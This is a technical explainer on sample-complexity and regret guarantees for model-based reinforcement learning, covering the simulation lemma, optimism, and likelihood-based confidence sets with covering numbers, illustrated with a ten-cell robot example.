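# Sample-complexity guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning: covering numbers, total variation and decoupling

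## The learning problem and the form of the guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps and improves from the rewards it receives. In model-based methods, the agent uses recorded experience to fit a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action, and then plans inside that model to find good behaviour. Engineers use these methods widely in robotics and control. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe maximum-likelihood fitting followed by planning as perhaps the most standard and simplest version.

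Collecting experience takes time and causes wear, so it matters how much a reinforcement learning method needs. A sample-complexity guarantee is a theorem that bounds the number of episodes needed to learn, with high probability, behaviour that is nearly as good as the best possible. For model-based learning, these theorems combine the size of the set of candidate models, the distance between learned and true next-state distributions, and a measure of how well a model's accuracy on past behaviour carries over to new behaviour.

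### Episodes, policies and value

The standard setting is the episodic Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a number of steps H (the horizon), a starting state, a reward r(s, a) at each step, and a transition rule P*. After action a in state s, the next state is drawn from the distribution P*(· | s, a), which does not depend on earlier states or actions. Theorists often assume that the rewards are known and the transition rule is unknown, and scale the rewards so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues point out that this scaling is more general than capping each step's reward at 1/H, because it allows a single large reward at the end.

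Our example is a robot on a floor of ten cells, in two rows of five. It starts in the bottom left corner and can go up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. It also stays where it is if it drives into a wall. An episode has eight steps, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it is in the top right corner at the eighth step and 0 otherwise.

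A policy π prescribes an action, or a distribution over actions, for each step and state. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode. The policy of moving right along the bottom row, then up, then continuing to push against the wall needs five successful moves in seven attempts, which happens with probability 0.974. No policy does better, so the optimal value V* is 0.974. V_P(π) denotes the value of π under another model P. In a model where moves succeed with probability 0.8, this policy has value 0.852.

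The visitation distribution of a policy is the distribution over state-action pairs that the policy produces in the true environment. Under the direct route, the robot is still in its starting cell at step 2 with probability 0.1 and one cell to the right with probability 0.9. It never enters the other four cells of the top row. A learner that runs only this policy collects no transitions from those cells, however many episodes it runs, and much of the theory deals with the consequences.

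### Regret and sample complexity

Before each of K episodes the learner, meaning the algorithm, picks a policy π_k, runs it once and records the states and actions. Its regret is the total shortfall against the best policy:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V* − V(π_k) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

A learner that left the robot in its corner for a hundred episodes and took the direct route from then on would have a regret of 97.4, whatever K is. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

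Sample complexity measures how many episodes a learner needs to output a good policy, regardless of the reward it loses while learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC (probably approximately correct) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy within ε of optimal after N(ε, δ) episodes. This criterion suits a system that is trained before deployment, whereas regret, which counts the lost reward, suits one that must perform while it learns.

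### Model classes and realizability

The algorithm's designer supplies a model class M, the set of candidate transition models from which the learner chooses. For the robot, M could be the slip class, which contains 101 models. In each model, every move succeeds with the same probability p, where p ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. M could instead be the table class, which contains every possible table of next-state probabilities. Each table has forty rows (ten cells times four actions) of ten numbers.

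Realizability is the assumption that P* belongs to M. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) calls it standard, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some form of it as universal among methods that approximate models or value functions. The slip class satisfies realizability on the floor described above, but it would not if one cell were oily and the wheels slipped more often there than elsewhere. The table class would still satisfy it with the oily cell, or with any other irregularity that stays the same from step to step, but searching that class takes far more data.

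Many reinforcement learning methods skip the model and learn values directly. They use a class F of functions f(s, a) that estimate the reward still to come, and they hope to find Q*, the function that gives the reward to come under optimal play. Here realizability means that Q* belongs to F, and the usual guarantees require more. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard method of this kind, repeatedly runs a regression whose target is the Bellman backup of its current estimate:

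(T f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[max_{a′} f(s′, a′)], where s′ is drawn from P*(· | s, a).

For the regression to succeed, F has to contain T f for every f in F, a condition called Bellman completeness. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) points out that adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but can destroy completeness. For example, the class that contains only Q* is complete, since the backup of Q* is Q*. If one wrong guess f is added, the class also needs the backup of f, the backup of that backup, and so on, to stay complete.

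A maximum-likelihood fit avoids the problem because its target is always P*, which belongs to the model class by realizability. All computation after the fit uses the fitted model. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, list among the advantages of model-based learning that it does not require Bellman completeness. Chen and Jiang proved that, for a fixed dataset with adequate coverage, a polynomial guarantee requires no condition on the model class beyond realizability.

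The exemption requires a stronger realizability assumption. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, note that a realizable model class always yields a realizable class of value functions, but the converse fails in general. Suppose the lights above the robot flickered at random and the state included the flicker. A value function could ignore the flicker because it does not affect the reward, but a realizable model class would have to contain a model that describes it correctly.

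### Three distances between distributions

The proofs measure the error of a model by comparing its next-state distribution with the true one. They use three distances. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes x:

- total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|
- squared Hellinger distance: Hel²(p, q) = ½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²
- KL divergence: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Total variation (TV) is the distance that matters for decisions. It equals the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any event, or in the expectation of any function with values between 0 and 1. Future reward is such a function, so if a model's next-state distribution is within 0.1 of the truth in TV, the error in that single step changes the expected future reward by at most 0.1.

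Each time the robot tries to move, it either moves or slips, at random. The table compares the true distribution, in which the robot moves with probability 0.9, with two wrong models.

| Distance from the true coin (0.9) | Model with 0.8 | Model with 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0101 | 0.0513 |
| KL, truth relative to model | 0.0367 | infinite |

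Both models have the same TV error, but the one with success probability 1.0 is easier to detect. It gives slips probability zero, so a single slip rules it out and its KL divergence is infinite. Telling 0.8 from the true value of 0.9 takes on the order of a hundred moves.

These inequalities connect the three:

Hel² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · Hel, and TV² ≤ 2 Hel² ≤ KL.

Pinsker's inequality strengthens the bound between the first and last terms of the second chain to TV² ≤ KL/2. For the model with 0.8, the second chain is 0.0100 ≤ 0.0201 ≤ 0.0367. Foster and Rakhlin, like Hu and colleagues, define squared Hellinger distance without the factor ½, so their values are twice those here. In general, TV and Hellinger distance do not bound KL from above, as the last column of the table shows. Such a bound requires the extra assumption that the ratio p/q stays bounded. Ye and colleagues make such an assumption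 with a constant B, and it would exclude the model with 1.0.

Fitting a model by likelihood controls the squared Hellinger distance. For a finite class M, Hu and colleagues give a squared distance of order log(|M|/δ)/n after n independent trajectories. Value depends on total variation, which behaves like the square root of this squared distance. Errors in value therefore shrink only like 1/√n, which is why the theorem below has a square root.

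### The typical theorem

In words: with high probability, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, times the square root of the class's complexity, times the square root of a constant that measures how hard it is to explore, times a power of the horizon. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithmic factors in K and H,

Regret(K) ≤ C · H · √( K · d · log(N/δ) ),

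where C is a numerical constant.

N is the covering number, the number of models needed to approximate every model in M to a fine tolerance. For a finite class, N can be |M|. Some proofs use the somewhat larger bracketing number instead. The guarantee depends on N only through log N, which grows by about 0.7 when N doubles. For the slip class, log N is log 101, or about 4.6. For tabular models, Wang and colleagues bound the log bracketing number by |S|²|A| times a logarithm of the tolerance, which is 400 times that logarithm for the robot.

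The decoupling constant d accounts for the extra error that can arise when a model learned from old policies' data is applied to a new policy. In the slip class, a move in any cell is as informative as a move in any other, so d = 1. In the table class, data from one cell carry no information about the others, and d can reach the number of state-action pairs, 40.

Foster and Rakhlin present a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues showing that the guarantee cannot do without d. For any number of states S and any horizon H, there is a class of environments with two actions and log|M| = log S in which every algorithm has expected regret of order √(min{S, 2^H} · K), capped at K. With a million states and a horizon of 20, log|M| is only about 14, but the learner needs roughly a million episodes before its average loss becomes small. Realizability and a small class do not help because the hard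 environments behave like a combination lock, where failed attempts give almost no information about the remaining ones.

The factor H appears because an error can enter at each of the H steps, and its power varies with the paper and the reward scaling. Ye and colleagues, with total reward in [0, 1], obtain H · log B · √(K · d · log|M|) when no adversary tampers with the data. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) also has a leading H, but allows a reward of 1 at every step. Rescaling the total reward to 1 removes this explicit H, although d and log N can still grow with the horizon in that analysis because both refer to whole trajectories. Wang and colleagues remove every polynomial dependence on H when the dynamics are the same at each step.

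Because values lie in [0, 1], regret is at most K, so the theorem's bound is trivial until K exceeds roughly H² · d · log N. With C set to 1 and δ dropped, this threshold is about 300 episodes for the slip class and about a million episodes, times a logarithmic factor, for the table class.

### From regret to sample complexity

A learner with low regret has played mostly good policies, but low regret does not identify which ones. The learner therefore outputs the uniform mixture of π_1, …, π_K, which draws one of the K policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Hu and colleagues define such mixtures formally. The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its members, so its shortfall is exactly Regret(K)/K. The draw has to happen once per episode, because redrawing at every step could leave the robot switching between left and right in front of a pillar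 that half the policies pass on one side and half on the other.

Dividing the regret bound by K and requiring the result to be at most ε gives

K ≥ C² · H² · d · log(N/δ) / ε².

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of episodes. For ε = 0.1, again with C = 1 and δ dropped, the slip class needs about 30,000 episodes and the table class a hundred million or more. These worst-case numbers are loose. Every model in the slip class with p above 0 makes the direct route optimal, so a learner that took it from the first episode would lose nothing. For tables, Steier cites a minimax rate of |S||A|H³/ε², up to logarithms, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. That rate applies to rewards of up to 1 per step. With the total scaled to 1, it becomes |S||A|H/ε², or 32,000 episodes for the robot. Most of the gap between this figure and the hundred million arises because the theorem covers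 arbitrary model classes.

Liu and colleagues let the learner run extra exploratory policies alongside π_k. Their bound on the sum of V* − V(π_k) is then not strictly a regret bound, because the learner also played those exploratory policies, but the mixture argument still works once one counts the extra episodes.

The reverse conversion, from a PAC guarantee to a regret bound, gives a weaker rate. Suppose an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in c/ε² episodes and then plays it for the rest of the K episodes. Its regret is at most c/ε² + εK, and the best choice of ε makes this of order K^(2/3) instead of √K. Steier describes a stronger criterion, due to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, under which an algorithm must meet the PAC requirement at every ε simultaneously. An algorithm that satisfies it also has near-optimal regret.

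### The steps of the proof

The proof has four steps, starting with optimism. In episode k, the learner keeps every model whose likelihood on the data is close to the best, then chooses the model and policy π_k that together give the highest value. As long as P* is among the models it keeps, this value is at least V*, so the episode's regret is at most the difference between the value of π_k in the chosen model and its value in the real environment. The simulation lemma bounds this difference by the sum of the model's one-step TV errors along the states that π_k visits. A likelihood bound then shows that the chosen model's total squared Hellinger error on data from earlier policies is at most of order log(N/δ), up to logarithmic factors. Decoupling converts that into a bound on the error under π_k itself, with an extra factor of d, and summing over the K episodes with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality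 gives a regret bound that scales as √(K · d · log(N/δ)).

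## How model error becomes value error

The second step of the proof uses the simulation lemma to convert errors in next-state probabilities into an error in the value of a policy. The lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm modelled only the states it had visited often, and they needed to know how accurate the estimates for a state had to be before they could safely be used for planning. Later papers have sharpened the lemma and given much shorter proofs.

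### Swapping one transition at a time

For a policy π and a model P, let V_{h,P}(s) be the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode when the state at step h is s, π chooses the actions and P generates the transitions. No reward follows the last step, H, so V_{H+1,P} = 0.

Now consider a hybrid episode in which the first j transitions come from the real environment P* and all later ones come from the model. Let W_j be its expected total reward. With j = 0 the whole episode takes place in the model, so W_0 = V_P(π). With j = H it takes place in reality, so W_H = V(π). The gap between the two is therefore a telescoping sum:

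V_P(π) − V(π) = Σ_h [ W_{h−1} − W_h ], summed over h = 1, …, H.

The hybrids W_{h−1} and W_h differ only in the transition at step h. Before it, both follow P*, so they collect the same expected reward and reach the pair (s_h, a_h) with the same probabilities, namely those of the policy's true visitation distribution. At step h, one hybrid draws the next state s′ from P and the other draws it from P*. From then on both follow P, so in either case the rest of the episode is worth V_{h+1,P}(s′). Hence

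V_P(π) − V(π) = Σ_h E_{π,P*} [ E_{s′∼P} V_{h+1,P}(s′) − E_{s′∼P*} V_{h+1,P}(s′) ],

where P and P* inside the brackets stand for the next-state distributions at (s_h, a_h).

This identity is exact. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, derive it by applying the model's Bellman equation at each step of a real trajectory and cancelling the intermediate values. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a version for any two decision processes with the same initial-state distribution, even if their rewards differ.

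The formula pairs real visits with the model's value function because, in the derivation, every transition before the swapped one is real and every transition after it comes from the model. Swapping in the opposite order, so that the model's transitions come first and the real ones after, pairs visits in the learned model with the true value function. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a bound of that kind. The first form suits a learner that gathers its own data, because running π in the real environment produces samples from exactly the distribution in the formula, and the learner can compute V_{h+1,P} from P.

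On the direct route, the robot's value is 0.852 under the model in which moves succeed with probability 0.8, compared with 0.974 when they succeed with probability 0.9. The robot makes seven attempts to move and needs five successes, so an attempt decides the outcome when exactly four of the other six succeed. Each attempt contributes 0.1 times the probability of that event to the gap in value. The contributions fall from 0.025 for the first attempt to 0.010 for the last and add up to the full gap of 0.122.

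### Total variation and the factor H

The total reward of an episode is at most 1, so V_{h+1,P} takes values between 0 and 1. Each term is therefore at most the TV distance between the two next-state distributions, which gives the simulation lemma in the form that the regret proof uses:

|V_P(π) − V(π)| ≤ Σ_h E_{π,P*} [ TV( P(· | s_h, a_h), P*(· | s_h, a_h) ) ].

If the one-step error is at most ε everywhere, the right-hand side is at most Hε, which is the source of the factor H in the regret bound. This is a worst case, because the bound allows the whole reward of the episode to depend on each step. On the direct route, the TV error is 0.1 for each attempt until the robot arrives, and zero once it is pushing against the wall, because both models keep it there. The robot makes 5.52 attempts on average before it arrives or runs out of time, so the lemma gives 0.55, about four and a half times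 the true gap. Wang and colleagues remove the linear factor H by tracking the variance of the next-state value instead of its full range.

The error bound has a larger power of H in papers that allow a reward of 1 at every step, because the value function at step h + 1 can then be as large as H − h. The per-step errors now sum to at most εH(H − 1)/2. The largest possible value also grows from 1 to H, so the bound relative to that maximum is still linear in the horizon.

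Kearns and Singh required far more accuracy. Every transition probability had to be within α of the truth, where α is of order (ε/(N·T·G))² for N states, T steps and a largest possible return of G. Their proof compares whole paths. It sets aside the paths that use any transition with probability below √α, since a policy rarely takes such a transition, and shows that the model and the truth give every other path nearly the same probability. For the robot, with G = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, α is about 1.6 in a million, up to a constant. The telescoped bound needs only a TV error of at most 0.0125 per step, which probabilities accurate to 0.0025 guarantee. The looser analysis was enough for Kearns and Singh, because they only needed the required accuracy to be polynomial in 1/T to get a polynomial learning time.

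### Why the error does not grow exponentially

Practitioners often report that long rollouts of a learned model go badly wrong, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. A bound of Hε therefore looks suspiciously small. A second proof of the lemma shows why the bound grows only linearly in H.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, run the real process and the model side by side with the same actions, coupling the random draws at each step so that the next states agree as often as possible. While the current states agree, the next states differ with probability exactly equal to the one-step TV error. Once the states differ, the proof bounds the loss for the whole episode by its maximum, which is 1 in the scaling used here, so later errors add nothing to the bound. The value gap is therefore at most the probability that the processes ever separate, which is at most the sum of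 the one-step probabilities.

Ahmed and Khalil let the distributions depend on the entire history, so their version needs no Markov assumption. They use it for a benchmark in which one language model simulates the workers and shops of a city while another manages the assembly of desk lamps there. They built the simulator from situations that the tested model had met in a real attempt at the task, because the bound weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. They did not estimate the one-step errors, so the lemma motivates the simulator's design but does not quantify its accuracy.

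Model error can grow exponentially with the number of steps when it is measured as distance between states. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the dynamics can stretch distances by a factor L per step, a one-step prediction error of ε can grow to roughly εL^H/(L − 1) after H steps. With L = 2, an error of one millimetre can become about a metre after ten steps.

A small TV error means that the model's next state is usually exactly right. A deterministic model that is always one millimetre off has a TV error of 1 at every step, so the lemma's bound is useless. The identity is still informative for such models, since each term is the difference between V_{h+1,P} at the predicted state and at the true one. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observes that if the value function changes by at most L_V per unit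 of distance, each term is at most L_V·ε when the predicted state is within ε of the true one. The bound on the sum is again linear in the horizon for a fixed L_V, but L_V can itself grow exponentially with the horizon, because a system that amplifies small displacements tends to have a value function that is very sensitive to them.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a discounted bound for deterministic models under the condition γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, where γ is the discount factor and L_f and L_π limit how strongly the dynamics and the policy respond to changes in their inputs. The condition is severe. With γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1, the dynamics would have to roughly halve distances at every step. If the dynamics merely preserve distances, L_π has to be about 0.01 or less, so the policy can hardly react to the state.

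Linear error growth is also about the best one can expect. Jiang points out that almost all algorithms that learn from single transitions, including many model-free ones, have at least linear error growth, and that the error of popular model-free methods often grows quadratically when they are used for planning. He thinks the poor reputation of model-based learning probably comes more from the wrong kind of one-step errors than from their accumulation.

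### The discounted form and its tight version

Much of the literature has no fixed horizon and instead multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which plays the part of H. Let ε_T bound the L1 distance between the model's and the true next-state distributions in every state, which is twice the TV error, and let ε_R bound the error in the reward. The classical simulation lemma is then

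|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the second term comes from the range of the value function, and the other comes from the effective number of steps at which a wrong transition can occur.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the lemma's standard bound can be very loose. The usual proof bounds the value gap at the current step by a one-step error plus γ times the gap at the next step. This recursion adds ε_T of error in the state distribution at each step, without limit. With ε_T = 0.1, the implied L1 distance between the state distributions under the true and learned models reaches its maximum of 2 after 20 steps, but the recursion keeps adding to it.

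Their remedy is to follow the probability on which the two processes still agree. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus their TV distance. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the existing overlap survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. This number shrinks towards zero and can never become negative. On the overlapping part the two processes can differ only in their rewards, by at most ε_R. On the rest they can differ by the full reward of 1. Summing over time with the discount gives

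|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, where no policy can have a value above 100.

| L1 error ε_T | TV error | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4.95 | 4.72 |

In the first row the classical bound is almost five times the largest value that exists. In the last row the two nearly coincide.

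A pair of two-state environments attains the new bound exactly. In the true environment, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, state 2 gives nothing, and the agent never leaves its starting state. In the model, state 1 gives a reward of 1 − ε_R, and the agent moves from it to state 2 with probability ε_T/2 per step. Starting from state 1, the true value is 100. With ε_T = 0.1 and ε_R = 0, the model's value is 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.95), or 16.8, which gives the difference of 83.2 in the table. The chance of moving to state 2 acts like a lower discount factor, 0.9405 instead of 0.99, so a small error in the same direction at every step shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

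The same argument works with a fixed horizon. If the TV error is 0.1 at each of the robot's seven attempts, adding the errors gives a bound of 0.7, while using the overlap gives 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52.

Regret proofs still use the linear bound because it needs only the average error along the policy's own path, which data can control, whereas Lobel and Parr need an error limit that holds in every state. Their sharper bound would also gain little when the model is accurate, where the theory is most informative. The classical bound is the first-order expansion of the sharper one around zero error, so no linear bound can do better as the model becomes accurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that further gains must come from changing the simulator's training objective.

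### A worst case over all value functions

Such gains are possible because the simulation lemma replaces V_{h+1,P} with the worst function between 0 and 1. Some errors in the model may not change the expectation of V_{h+1,P}.

Suppose an environment has two states, a red lamp and a green lamp, and the agent can work or rest. Working earns 1/8 at each of eight steps and resting earns nothing, whatever the lamp's colour. The lamp changes colour at every step in the real environment but never in the model, so the next-state distributions do not overlap and the TV error is 1, its maximum, everywhere. Yet always working has value 1 in both the environment and the model. Its future reward does not depend on the lamp's colour, so every term of the identity is zero, while the TV bound is 8.

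The value error depends on the policy as well as the model. Consider a policy that works only while the lamp is red, in an eight-step episode that starts with red. In the model the lamp stays red, so the policy works on all eight steps and has value 1. In reality the lamp is red only every other step, so the policy works half the time and has value 0.5. Although the lamp has no effect on reward, the model's estimate is off by 0.5 for this policy, while it is exact for a policy that ignores the lamp.

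The theory measures model error in total variation, although this is a looser measure, mainly because one bound then covers every value function the algorithm might need. An algorithm chooses its policy and model together after seeing the data, and both change between episodes, so the relevant value function is not known in advance. Likelihood fitting can provide a total variation bound. Training losses that target value error directly are designed to recover the tightness lost by covering all these value functions at once.

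### How optimism reduces regret to one inequality

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas regret compares two policies in one environment. Suppose a learner fits a single model P and plays the policy π̂ that is best in it. Let π* be the policy that is truly optimal. Since V_P(π*) is at most V_P(π̂),

V* − V(π̂) ≤ [ V* − V_P(π*) ] + [ V_P(π̂) − V(π̂) ].

Lobel and Parr use this decomposition to show that planning in an approximate model loses at most twice the simulation error in value. Ranking two policies in a model likewise involves an error for each. The doubling is harmless when the model is accurate everywhere. For a learner that collects its own data, the first bracket is the main difficulty, because it contains the model's error along the path of π*, which the learner may never have visited.

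If every move into the top right corner fails in the robot's table, every policy has value 0 in the model, so leaving the starting corner is no better than staying. If the robot stays, its episodes match the model perfectly and the second bracket is zero. The regret is 0.974 per episode, all of it from the first bracket, and more data from that policy will not correct the table.

Optimism removes the first bracket. While P* remains among the models that the learner keeps, the pair (P*, π*) is one of its options in episode k, so the pair (P_k, π_k) that it chooses has a value V_{P_k}(π_k) of at least V*. Therefore

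V* − V(π_k) ≤ V_{P_k}(π_k) − V(π_k) ≤ Σ_h E_{π_k,P*} [ TV( P_k(· | s_h, a_h), P*(· | s_h, a_h) ) ].

The right-hand side no longer contains the optimal policy. It is now the simulation lemma for the policy that the learner plays, with the error measured in the states this policy visits. An episode can have large regret only if P_k is substantially wrong along the path of π_k, and the episode then produces data from that path. For the stuck robot, the true table is still among the candidates, so the chosen pair has value at least 0.974 and its policy goes where the chosen model predicts reward. If the reward is not there, the observed transitions are evidence against the model.

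*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that the argument needs optimism only at the initial state. It splits an episode's regret into the optimal value at the initial state minus the predicted value there, plus the error along the path the policy takes. The first part is zero or negative if the prediction is at least the optimal value, and the bound still holds if predictions for later states are too low.

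Belomestny and colleagues give a short version of this argument for tables of transition probabilities. Their algorithm keeps every table whose rows lie within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies. This distance shrinks like √(|S|/n), where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair. Optimism and the lemma then bound the regret by a sum of terms proportional to 1/√n over the learner's visits. This sum is of order H²|S|√(|A|K), up to logarithms, when the reward at each step is at most 1 and the transition rule may change from step to step. Scaling the total reward to 1 removes one factor of H. With a general model class there are no visit counts to sum, and the learner must use likelihood alone to decide which models remain consistent with its data.

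## How much data pins down the model: likelihood and covering numbers

The log-likelihood of a model P on n recorded transitions (s_i, a_i, s′_i) is

L_n(P) = Σ_i log P(s′_i | s_i, a_i), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the model in M with the highest L_n. An optimistic learner instead keeps a version space of every model whose log-likelihood is within a threshold β of the highest. The threshold must be large enough to keep the true model P* in the version space, since the optimism argument fails otherwise, and small enough that every model in the version space predicts the recorded transitions well. For a finite class, β = 2 log(|M|/δ) meets both requirements with probability at least 1 − δ.

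### The proof for a finite class

Fix a candidate model P and score each recorded transition by the square root of its likelihood ratio:

R_i = √( P(s′_i | s_i, a_i) / P*(s′_i | s_i, a_i) ).

The next state comes from P*. Given s_i, a_i and everything that happened earlier, the expected score is therefore

E[R_i] = Σ_{s′} P*(s′) √( P(s′)/P*(s′) ) = Σ_{s′} √( P(s′) P*(s′) ) = 1 − Hel²_i,

where Hel²_i is the squared Hellinger distance between the two next-state distributions at (s_i, a_i). The last step expands the square in the definition of that distance and uses the fact that both distributions sum to 1. In the robot's model with success probability 0.8, a successful move scores √(0.8/0.9) = 0.943 and a slip scores √(0.2/0.1) = 1.414. With the true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.9899, which falls short of 1 by the squared Hellinger distance of 0.0101.

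Now let Z_n be the product of the factors R_i · exp(Hel²_i) over all n transitions. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), each new factor has a conditional expectation of at most 1. This makes Z_n a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value. It starts at 1, so its expectation is never above 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds |M|/δ with probability at most δ/|M|. Adding up these probabilities over all the models in M (a union bound) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Z_n stays below |M|/δ for all of them. The logarithm of the product of the R_i is half the difference in log-likelihood, so taking logarithms gives, for every P in M,

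Σ_i Hel²_i ≤ ½ [ L_n(P*) − L_n(P) ] + log(|M|/δ).

Both requirements follow from this inequality. Its left side is never negative, so no model can beat P* by more than 2 log(|M|/δ) in log-likelihood, and P* stays in the version space. If P is also in the version space, its log-likelihood is within β of the best in M and hence at most β below that of P*. The right side is then at most β/2 + log(|M|/δ), so

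Σ_i Hel²_i ≤ 2 log(|M|/δ) and Σ_i TV²_i ≤ 4 log(|M|/δ).

The bound on total variation uses TV² ≤ 2 Hel². Without realizability, that is, if the class did not contain P*, every model in it might fit far worse than P*, and membership in the version space would then be weak evidence that a model is close to P*.

The error bound needs the square root. The plain ratio P/P* has an expectation of at most 1 for every P, so the same argument with plain ratios shows that P* survives, even with the smaller threshold log(|M|/δ), but it does not bound the error of P. The expectation of the square root is less than 1 by exactly the squared Hellinger distance between P and P*. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses the plain ratio to show survival and the square root to bound the error, and traces the square-root argument to Tong Zhang's 2006 work on density estimation.

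### A total that does not grow with the data

The bound on the summed error does not depend on n. For a class of a million models and δ = 0.01, the squared TV errors add up to at most 4 log(10⁸), or about 73.7. The root-mean-square TV error on the visited state-action pairs is therefore at most 0.086 after 10,000 transitions and at most 0.0086 after a million. Squaring the number of models, to 10¹², raises the bound at 10,000 transitions only to 0.114.

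The total can stay fixed because a model with a persistent error keeps losing likelihood. On the robot's floor, the model with success probability 0.8 loses an average of 0.0367 in log-likelihood per attempted move, which is its KL divergence. For the slip class with δ = 0.01, the threshold β is 18.4, so this model typically drops out after about 500 attempts. The theorem guarantees its removal only after about 1,830 attempts, when its squared Hellinger errors would sum to more than β.

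The simulation lemma uses the sum of unsquared TV errors, which can grow with n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(4n log(|M|/δ)), or 858 for the million models and 10,000 transitions. The √n in this bound becomes the √K in the regret bound.

The summed squared Hellinger error is at most β/2 + log(|M|/δ), so a smaller β gives a tighter bound. With β = 0 the bound halves to log(|M|/δ), but the version space then contains only the best-fitting model. P* is rarely the model that fits a finite sample best, so the learner would lose its guarantee of optimism. Published bounds often have larger constants. Wang and colleagues quote a lemma with β = 4 log(|M|/δ) and a total of 22 log(|M|/δ), which raises the 0.086 above to 0.28.

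### Data that the learner chose itself

The likelihood proof does not need independent samples, so it applies to a reinforcement learner, whose policy in each episode depends on what happened in all the earlier ones. The proof fixes the current state, the action and the whole history, then takes each expectation over the next state alone. However the learner chose its action, the next state still comes from P*(· | s_i, a_i). In their analysis of fixed datasets, Wang and colleagues even let an adversary choose the actions, provided that the transitions follow the true dynamics.

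Selecting data after collection breaks the proof. If an engineer deleted every episode in which the robot slipped, the remaining next states would no longer follow P*, and the model with success probability 1 would have the highest likelihood.

The learner rebuilds its version space before each of K episodes, and the guarantee has to hold every time. The usual solution is to apply the theorem with δ/K in place of δ, which changes log(|M|/δ) to log(K|M|/δ). With a million models and 10,000 episodes, the bound rises from 0.086 to 0.105. For a finite class, Ville's inequality avoids even this small increase. It is a stronger form of Markov's inequality for nonnegative supermartingales, and it bounds the probability that Z_n ever exceeds |M|/δ by δ/|M|, so one application covers all the episodes.

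When a learner cannot see the full state, it cannot score a model's next-state distributions, so *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* and Liu and colleagues apply the argument to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory includes the policy's action probabilities, but these are the same under both models and cancel in the likelihood ratio. The result bounds the sum, over past episodes, of the squared TV distance between the trajectory distributions that each episode's policy produces in the model and in the real environment.

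### Infinite classes and near-zero probabilities

If the success probability in the slip class can be any number between 0 and 1, instead of a multiple of 0.01, |M| is infinite and the bound is useless. The proof can instead use finitely many representatives, chosen so that every model is close to one of them. The covering number at tolerance ε is the smallest number of representatives needed to put every model within ε of one. In the most common version, the sup-norm cover, each probability under a model differs by at most ε from the same probability under its representative.

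This does not work directly with likelihood. Suppose the robot almost never slips, and one model gives slips a probability of 0.0005 while its representative gives them 0. They are very close in the sup norm, but the first slip lowers the model's log-likelihood by 7.6 and the representative's by infinity. The model can therefore stay in the version space after the data have ruled out its representative, and we then can't use a bound on the representative's error to bound the model's. A smaller ε does not help, because some model always has a slip probability between 0 and ε.

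A bracket encloses a group of models between a lower function l and an upper function u. For success probabilities between 0.90 and 0.91, u gives 0.91 to a move and 0.10 to a slip. These values sum to 1.01, so u is not a probability distribution, but it gives every outcome at least as high a value as any model in the group does. Its log-likelihood is therefore at least as high as theirs on any data, so the proof can use u to represent the group. The lower function is used only to ensure that the models in a bracket are close to u.

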